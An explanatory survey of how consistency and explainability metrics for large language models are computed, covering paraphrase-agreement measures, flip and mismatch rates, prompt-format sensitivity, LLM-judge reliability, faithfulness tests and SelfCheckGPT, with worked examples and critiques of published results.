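# Consistency and explainability metrics for large language models: how they are computed and where they disagree

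## What consistency and attribution metrics are meant to measure

Developers mostly judge large language models by accuracy, which is how many questions on a fixed list a model answers correctly. An accuracy score usually comes from one wording of each question, and it doesn't show why the model gave any answer. Consistency metrics measure how far a model's answers keep the same meaning when someone rewords or repeats a question. Attribution metrics measure how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, and related tests check whether an explanation reports those contributions correctly.

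*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for a consistency estimate, including predicting whether an answer is factual and showing users how much to trust it. Attribution matters most to people who have to account for a decision or find out why it went wrong.

### From prompt to text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model passes these through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. From the last token's final hidden state it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

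pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

Here lᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 1, and 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 0.5. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

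Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Researchers call this temperature 0 because lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the token with the largest logit. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the same prompt then yields the same text every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the text can vary. The choice between the two determines what a consistency test can detect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding so that any change in the answer comes from the change in wording. Resampling, which collects several answers to an identical prompt, is informative only at a temperature above 0.

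Many metrics use the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token or to a whole response. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For example, if a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.665 and 0.8, their natural logarithms are −0.408 and −0.223, which sum to −0.631, so the probability of the whole answer is 0.532.

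### Consistency is separate from correctness

Consistency is the degree to which a model gives answers with the same meaning to inputs with the same meaning, whether or not the answers are correct. To test it, researchers either sample several answers to the same prompt or build a paraphrase set, which consists of a question and rewordings that they have confirmed have the same meaning.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in three wordings, five times each, and all fifteen replies name Sydney. The model is perfectly consistent but wrong, since the capital is Canberra. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. Their strict definition requires that the greedy answer is incorrect and that every one of k further samples has the same meaning.

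When a question has a single right answer, two replies that differ in meaning cannot both be right, so a tester can detect an error without an answer key. Agreement does not show that either reply is right. Researchers still often grade a consistency metric by how well it predicts whether answers are factual. Wu and colleagues object to this because they treat consistency as a property of the model and the prompt. They argue that the standard should be human judgements of whether two responses mean the same thing. A metric can do well by one of these standards and poorly by the other, so a claim that it "works" needs to name the standard.

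The term "self-consistency" is confusing because it also names a method for answering questions. The method samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Its usual reference is *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a 2023 conference paper that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites. If five of nine attempts at a sum end in 42 and the other answers vary, the method returns 42. This is an answer rather than a measurement, although the share of attempts that gave it, five ninths, could serve as one.

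Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use "consistency" in yet another sense. They ask a model to write something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether its text has that property. Their score, (C − p) / (1 − p), corrects the agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance. On a yes-or-no test with 80% agreement and p = 0.5, the score is 0.6.

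### Faithfulness is separate from plausibility

An attribution score represents how much one part of the input contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the general form in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A method takes a model and an input and returns one number per input feature, dividing credit for the prediction among the features. Context attribution does this for the documents or sentences supplied in the prompt. Explanations can also be prose. In a self-explanation, a model writes the reasons for its own answer, including its step-by-step reasoning.

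An explanation of a model's output can look right and be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many earlier papers had not distinguished. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. For example, a model might label the film review "Superb acting, 9/10" as positive, with an explanation that highlights "superb". Most readers would accept that explanation. A tester then tries ablation, which means removing or masking part of the input to see how the output changes. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the label, but deleting "9/10" changes it to neutral. These results suggest that the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

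Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. The judge takes the explanation as a true account of the model's reasoning, and this has legal consequences. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also make an incorrect prediction and faithfully explain how it reached that prediction, which helps whoever has to find the fault.

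Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human grading of explanations can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. They reject human answer keys on similar grounds, since an annotator who marks the important words in a review is marking the words that should have mattered, which may not be the ones the model used. Testing whether users make better decisions with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached those answers.

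That leaves indirect tests. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
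- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Comprehensiveness measures how the output changes when a tester removes the highest-scored parts of the input, and sufficiency measures how it changes when the tester keeps only those parts. Both metrics rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse this assumption. In the phrase "not bad", for example, what "bad" contributes depends on the word before it.

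They also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose information. They want faithfulness reported as a matter of degree instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. A faithfulness score measured on film reviews therefore may not hold for legal questions.

### What a metric needs access to

Some metrics need only prompts and the model's replies. A tester can reword a question, resample it, or delete a document and see whether the answer changes. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that output-level methods, which use samples or token probabilities, also suit models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. One such method is semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

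Token probabilities reveal changes that don't appear in the generated text. Removing a sentence from the prompt might lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.60 while the model still answers "Canberra". Using token probabilities can also save computation, because a tester can score one response without generating ten more.

A tester with access to the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, can make all the other measurements too. They can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, or read the hidden states directly. Tan and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates whether the answer is wrong.

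Anyone can download an open-weight model and work at all of these levels. A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own servers and returns the reply. It withholds the weights, because they are the product, and the hidden states. Companies also have a motive to limit access to token probabilities, which carry more information than text and could help a competitor train an imitation.

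Customers get only partial access to a model's token probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows developers how to print the log-probability of each chosen token and of its most likely alternatives. OpenAI's interface lists at most 20 alternatives per position, which is too few to compute the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary. Chat interfaces also generally report probabilities only for text the model has just generated, while several attribution methods require the probability of a fixed response under an altered prompt.

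Several newer models give testers less access. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's separate guide to reasoning models adds that they cannot switch it off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol either, and that the interface does not return the raw reasoning text. A tester therefore cannot request greedy decoding from GPT-6 Astra, and has to sample each wording repeatedly to tell the effect of the wording from chance. Tests of self-explanations can use only the reasons that appear in the visible output.

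Other companies' interfaces have similar gaps. In 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide for developers who reuse software written for OpenAI's interface, listed log-probability requests as ignored. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

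Wu and colleagues chose open-weight models because they needed logits, and small ones to fit their hardware. Findings about metrics that need more than a model's text output come largely from small, open-weight models and may not apply to the largest closed systems.

### Tools for comparing answers and scores

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so most consistency metrics need a way to tell when answers match. One way is to use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Two answers usually count as equivalent if each follows from the other. "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "The capital is Canberra", but the reverse fails, so a strict two-way test separates two answers that most people would accept as the same. The more certainty a tester requires before accepting a match, the less consistent the language model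 will appear.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer, typically from written instructions and a reference answer. It can handle longer and looser text than an entailment model, but its verdict can depend on the wording of the instructions. Faghih and colleagues use both an LLM judge and an entailment model to check their rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each candidate asks for the same information as the original, and the entailment model checks that the original and the candidate entail each other. They discard any candidate that fails either check. The entailment check is useful because GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the candidates.

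To compare two metrics, or a metric with human ratings, researchers often use rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two scores put the same items in the same order. The common version is Spearman's ρ. With n items, no ties, and d for the difference between an item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a metric ranks four prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 and human raters rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, a metric that scores the prompts 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 correlates perfectly with one that scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even though the first metric's scores are all above an alarm threshold of 0.5 and the second's are all below it.

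### The families of metrics

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rewordings | A paraphrase set and the model's answer to each wording | How often the answers agree | Text only |
| Agreement across resamples | One prompt and several sampled answers | Share of matching answers, or their spread over meanings | Text only; some versions add token probabilities |
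| Generator-evaluator agreement | A model's output and its later verdict on that output | Agreement rate, corrected for chance | Text only |
| Token-probability estimates | A response and the probabilities of its tokens | A confidence score for the response | Token probabilities |
| Hidden-state probes | Hidden states, plus labelled answers for training | Estimated chance that an answer is wrong | Weights and hidden states |
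| Input attribution scores | An input, an output and a rule for what counts as "absent" | One number per part of the input | Weights for gradient methods; text or token probabilities for ablation |
| Removal tests of attribution scores | Attribution scores and inputs with parts removed | Change in the output, as in comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Token probabilities; text alone shows only whether the answer changed |
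| Context attribution | A response and the documents or sentences in the prompt | One score per document or sentence | Depends on the method; often the probability of a fixed response |
| Tests of self-explanations | A written explanation and the model's behaviour on altered inputs | How well the explanation matches the behaviour | Text only, including reasoning text where the developer releases it |

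## Agreement across reworded questions

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of factual statements with a word missing, each in several wordings. A model might have to complete both "The capital of Australia is ___" and "Australia's capital city is ___". The paper reported that the models of the time often answered differently when the wording changed.

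They measured consistency with an agreement rate, which is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a question has n wordings and nₐ of them produce answer a, then:

agreement = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five wordings of a question produce "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" twice, the agreement rate, or the share of answer pairs that match, is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies this measure to LLM judges.

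One-word completions are easy to compare. Current models write free text, and testers usually have another model write the rewordings, so a test now takes several steps. An error in any step can look like inconsistency in the model being tested.

### Building and scoring a paraphrase set

Faghih and colleagues use this procedure:

1. **Generate rewordings.** GPT-4.1-mini rewords each question, with a hint in the prompt to vary the results. Some hints concern structure, such as reordering clauses. Others request a tone, such as formal or casual.
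2. **Remove near-copies.** Software counts the words that a rewording shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. It keeps the rewording only if the result is below 0.8. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" shares five words with the six-word "What is the capital of Australia?", so it scores 0.83 and drops out. "Which city serves as the Australian capital?" scores 0.33 and stays.
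3. **Check equivalence.** Each rewording must also pass the LLM judge and the two-way entailment check, where the minimum score is 0.75.
4. **Collect answers.** The model under test answers every wording with greedy decoding.
5. **Turn answers into labels.** For factual questions, four language models grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label stands only if at least three graders agree, including both of the OpenAI models among them. For mathematics, software puts numbers into a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 match.
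6. **Compute the measures** from the labels.

The choice of labels in step 5 determines what counts as a disagreement. If the only labels are correct and incorrect, a model that alternates between "Sydney" and "Melbourne", which are both incorrect, gets the same label every time. Faghih and colleagues measured how much disagreement this hides by scoring the mathematics answers twice. With these two labels, GPT-3.5's answers to two randomly drawn wordings of a MATH-500 problem had different labels with a probability of 0.13. When every distinct number counted as its own label, the probability rose to 0.35. For GPT-4.1 it rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, since that model is nearly always right and gives few wrong answers that could differ.

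### What each measure counts

Suppose a model answers three questions in five wordings each:

| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | right | right | right | right | right |
| Question B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Question C | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

Faghih and colleagues define the following measures, here with their values for this example:

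| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions that the model gets right in the original wording | 67% |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings that it gets right, averaged over questions | 67% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions whose most common label is "correct" | 67% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose label in the original wording differs from their most common label | 67% |
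| Flip rate, right to wrong | Among questions right in the original wording, share whose majority label is not "correct" | 50% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Among questions wrong in the original wording, share whose majority label is "correct" | 100% |
| Conflicting sets | Share of questions with at least two different labels | 67% |
| Any | Share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording | 100% |
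| All | Share of questions that it gets right in every wording | 33% |

All three accuracies are 67%, so a tester who looked only at them would conclude that rewording made no difference. In fact the majority vote loses question B and gains question C, and these changes cancel. If A is the original accuracy, s the right-to-wrong flip rate and r the wrong-to-right flip rate, then:

majority-vote accuracy − original accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × s

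In the example, the accuracy change is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. It equals gains minus losses, while the mismatch rate is their sum.

"Any" and "all" scores also depend on how many wordings the tester uses. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others. It gets all of five wordings right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, but all of ten only 35% of the time. The "any" score rises with more wordings. A model that guesses at random among four options gets at least one of five wordings right 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. Scores for "any" and "all" are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings per question.

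The number of rewordings per question can vary even within one study. Faghih and colleagues' filters left an average of 8.44 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Adding GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge of equivalence lowered the average to 4.37. Under the independence assumption above, going from nine wordings to five would raise "all" from 39% to 59% with no change in the model.

A model's answers to different wordings of a question are not independent, because it tends to get some facts right and others wrong. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% accuracy across wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If its answers were independent, "all" would be about 22% with only five wordings. The actual figure was 58.5%, so the errors cluster on particular questions.

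### XParaCon

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measures how much accuracy varies between wordings. The test uses multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original, a rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and another by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time, so every wording has its own accuracy between 0 and 1. The score, XParaCon, is short for cross-paraphrase consistency:

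XParaCon = −log₂( (1/N) Σᵢ SD(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, aᵢ₃) )

Here aᵢⱼ is the accuracy on wording j of question i, SD is the standard deviation and N is the number of questions. Suppose a model's accuracies on three wordings of one question are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which have a sample standard deviation of 0.25. On a second question it is always right, so the standard deviation is 0. The mean of the two standard deviations is 0.125, which gives an XParaCon of 3. XParaCon rises by one point each time the mean standard deviation halves. It has no upper limit, because a model with no variation would score infinity.

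A model can have a high XParaCon and still be inaccurate or unstable in other respects. On the mathematics questions, Mistral-7B had a higher XParaCon than Llama-3.1-8B (2.73 compared with 1.92), although its accuracy was lower (34% compared with 74%). A model that is right in four of the eight option orders on every wording has a standard deviation of 0, even though its answer depends on where the options appear.

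Part of that gap comes from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark keeps only questions where Llama-3.1-8B got every option order right on one or two of the three wordings. This guarantees that Llama-3.1-8B looks inconsistent, and makes its score a poor baseline for other models. Training can also raise XParaCon while lowering accuracy. After Choi trained Llama-3.1-8B to check its answers against a rewording, its XParaCon on mathematics rose to 2.32 and its accuracy fell from 74% to 69%.

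### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier: four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Average accuracy usually differed from original accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3.

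The labels on individual questions changed much more. The highest mismatch rate was 23.3%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500, but it was measured on only 129 questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1%, even though its majority-vote accuracy equalled its original accuracy.

GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with its original answers and 38.4% with the majority vote, even though nearly 9% of the questions changed between correct and not correct. Of the questions it first got right, 11.3% became wrong under the majority vote, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Of the questions it first missed, 7.2% became right, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

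The mismatch rate for GPT-4.1 was higher still, at 13.9%. The additional 5 points come from questions where the model answered one wording incorrectly and declined to answer another. For weak models, these cases make up nearly all of the mismatch. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and only about 1 point of its 21.8% mismatch rate involved a correct answer. Switching between answering incorrectly and declining to answer is inconsistent, but it is little evidence of whether the model can retrieve a fact it knows.

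A model can also get a low mismatch rate by declining to answer almost every question. Llama-3.1 8B left 95.9% of SimpleQA unanswered and had a mismatch rate of 2.6%.

Conflicting sets reached about 47% in the worst cases, on three of the four benchmarks. This measure needs only one odd label among all the wordings, so it is always at least as strict as a majority vote. The published figures for it are not entirely consistent. For Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, the main results give 47.6%, but the appendix splits the same measure by whether the original answer was right, and the two parts combine to 65%. The appendix also gives two values of "all" for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. The "any" and "all" figures for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA agree throughout, and are safer to use:

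| Model and benchmark | All | Original accuracy | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |

Faghih and colleagues interpret "any" as an upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer to an open question, since a question about a city, for example, has thousands of possible answers. This argument is convincing for names and dates, but less so where only a few answers are plausible, such as a choice between two rival explanations of a common belief.

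They also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models reword a question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers on a subset of SimpleQA. But GPT-3.5 also declined far fewer questions, so while its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Some of the gain may come from guessing more often.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Long step-by-step reasoning also improved consistency on average, but not in every case. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500, but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA, where the 14B and 32B versions also got worse. Reasoning can help a model work through a problem, but it may not help much with recalling an obscure fact. The comparison is imperfect because the number of scored questions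 differs. For the 8B model on SimpleQA, it was 1,042 without reasoning and 813 with it.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. Scores fell significantly on the reworded questions, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. The models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, so most of them were too far apart to change places. The stable ranking therefore gives little assurance that two models with close scores would keep their order.

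### Prompt format and the scoring of answers

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the text around it, such as the instruction, the labels on the options or the requested form of the answer. Researchers summarise sensitivity to prompt format in three main ways. The range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across formats. The standard deviation measures how far accuracy typically falls from its mean. The mean rank correlation measures how similarly a group of models ranks under different formats.

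The range depends heavily on the worst format. If four formats give accuracies of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.40, the range is 0.32, even though three of them are within 0.02 of each other. The range also tends to grow as a tester tries more formats. In the best-known result of this kind, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 points, according to Faghih and colleagues.

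Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored each benchmark both by conventional rules and with an LLM judge.

For multiple-choice questions, the conventional rule takes the option with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. This can go wrong when a template requests a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the model is then likely to begin with "I" rather than a letter. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, the rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "fifty years" scores only half if the reference is "50 years".

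The change of scoring made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The mean rank correlation among the four open-weight models also rose on all three multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
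| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a correlation of 0.50 still means that the models' ranking depends considerably on the template. With only four models, though, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Adding the three closed models raises the figure to 0.90, but there is no conventional-scoring figure for all seven models to compare it with, because conventional scoring of these questions needs log-probabilities and Hua and colleagues applied it only to the open-weight models.

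Conventional scoring can also work if the software recognises equivalent expressions. On MATH, Hua and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 with both this method and an LLM judge. Older models showed the same pattern as newer ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018. This suggests that faulty scoring, and not just weaker models, produced much of the sensitivity in earlier tests.

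Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. Their own human check narrows the disagreement. They drew 50 questions from each benchmark, took one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark every answer. Correctness was identical across the 12 templates for only 73% of the questions:

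| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

The remaining 27% are what Faghih and colleagues call conflicting sets. On GPQA Diamond, 48% of sets are conflicting. Some of these conflicts may come from the markers, who agreed with each other least on NarrativeQA.

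The standard deviation of accuracy across templates can be tiny even when many questions are unstable, because gains and losses cancel across a large benchmark. Gemma-2's correctness changed on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions in the human check. If 140 questions in a 1,000-question benchmark came out right or wrong by an independent coin toss under each template, and the other 860 never changed, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be √(140 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.006. Hua and colleagues measured a similar value, 0.005, for Gemma-2. Gains and losses also cancel in the mismatch results for GPT-4.1.

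Hua and colleagues also cite a high Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that equals 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. κ was 0.81 with all six benchmarks pooled, but between 0.67 and 0.79 for each one separately. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks makes the questions differ more from one another, which raises κ without making any answer more stable.

Both groups found that averages barely move, although a substantial minority of individual answers change. Hua and colleagues show that when a benchmark score swings widely, the scoring should be checked first. Their results do not show that users can expect the same answer after rewording a request, particularly because the templates leave the question itself unchanged.

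### Whether the judge is sensitive to wording

If an LLM judge replaces rigid scoring, the judge's own consistency matters too. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. The judges decided whether a statement was factually correct, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two responses.

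A judge may also change its verdict when the identical prompt is repeated, so Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract this effect. Each judge saw both instructions twice. They computed its agreement between the two wordings and its agreement with itself on one wording:

cost of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the identical prompt

For example, Claude Haiku's coherence ratings matched 79.2% of the time across wordings and 99.8% of the time on identical prompts, which gives −0.206. The averages over judges were:

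| Task | Mean cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 |
| Factual correctness | −0.057 |
| Preference between responses | −0.045 |
| Relevance | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter. Because models from one company probably share weaknesses, the researchers grouped the judges by company before testing whether each average loss clearly exceeded 0.02. Only the losses for coherence and factual correctness did. Much of the coherence loss comes from its five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts. The loss shrank to 0.074 when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low.

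Subtracting agreement on reworded prompts from self-agreement on identical ones can make an inconsistent judge look stable. On coherence prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 67.0% self-agreement when the prompts were identical and 61.6% agreement when they were reworded, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude any result with self-agreement below 90%. Their set of judges includes no OpenAI models.

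None of these tasks quite matches the tests above, where the judge compares an answer with a reference answer, which is probably easier than judging facts without one. The tester also keeps the judge's instruction fixed, so changes in its wording cannot cause differences between templates. The instruction can still affect how strict the judge is with every answer.

Grading errors affect some measures more than others. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, and a model answers all ten wordings of a question correctly. At least one label would be wrong in 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of such sets, making the answers appear to conflict. "All" would fall by the same amount, but the majority label would hardly ever change. Using four graders, as Faghih and colleagues do, helps reduce this problem.

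Hua and colleagues tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and most results barely changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the choice of judge alone made a fourfold difference in measured sensitivity. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded it and 0.020 when it graded itself.

### Rewordings that change the question

A consistency test assumes that every wording of a question has the same meaning. If a question about visitors who were "at least 18" becomes one about visitors "over 18", the correct count may change, and a model that answers both versions correctly will appear inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answer labels, which inflated disagreement for every judge. For the new version, they checked the structure of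 the instructions automatically, but no independent reviewer confirmed that the instructions in each pair require the same judgement.

Faghih and colleagues had five people compare about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgments agreed with the automatic filters on 98.0% of pairs for TruthfulQA, 96.9% for SimpleQA, 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K. If 7.6% of GSM8K rewordings were faulty and the faults fell at random, a set of eight would contain at least one faulty rewording 47% of the time. Many faults would leave the answer unchanged, but one that changed it could distort both "all" and the share of conflicting sets.

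The effect is visible in a stricter version of the test, where GPT-5 also had to accept each rewording. Agreement with the human verdicts on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%, and mismatch rates changed as follows:

| Model | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |

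Faghih and colleagues take this as evidence that their conclusions hold under stricter filtering. The evidence supports this for the weaker models, but half of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent inconsistency disappeared. They also describe their results as a conservative lower bound, because real users phrase questions in more varied ways than the filters allow. That argument works only if faulty rewordings add little to the measured inconsistency, and their share of it grows as models improve. A strong model's mismatch rate of 2% or 3% may be due as much to the rewordings as to the model.

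## Agreement across repeated answers to the same prompt

Testers can avoid faulty rewordings by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they agree. The main measures differ in how they compare the answers.

### Mean pairwise similarity

The simplest measure scores the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and averages the scores. For M answers s₁ to s_M:

mean pairwise similarity = 2 / (M(M − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ)

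*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this measure as a baseline, with Rouge-L as the similarity function. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. A common version divides twice the length of that sequence by the total number of words in both texts.

Rouge-L compares word sequences without accounting for meaning. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" contradict each other but share three words in order, so they score 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra" give the same answer but score only 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. The remaining pair, "Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", scores 0, and the mean for the three answers is 0.38.

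An entailment model can replace Rouge-L, scoring a pair of answers 1 if they entail each other and 0 otherwise. The mean score across pairs is the same agreement rate that testers compute for reworded questions, except that the answers here all come from the same prompt.

### SelfCheckGPT

One score for a whole response is of little use when the response is long, because a biography may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced a method in *SelfCheckGPT* that scores each sentence separately. It takes one main response, samples N more responses to the same prompt, and checks every sentence of the main response against every sample:

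score of sentence i = (1/N) × Σₙ xᵢₙ

In the version that uses an LLM judge, xᵢₙ is 0 if the judge finds that sample n supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. If the main response gives a woman's birthplace as Leeds and seven of ten samples agree, the sentence scores 0.3.

*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the other ways to compute x. One uses BERTScore, which compares word vectors. Another generates questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. A third uses an entailment model, and a fourth uses n-grams, which are short runs of words.

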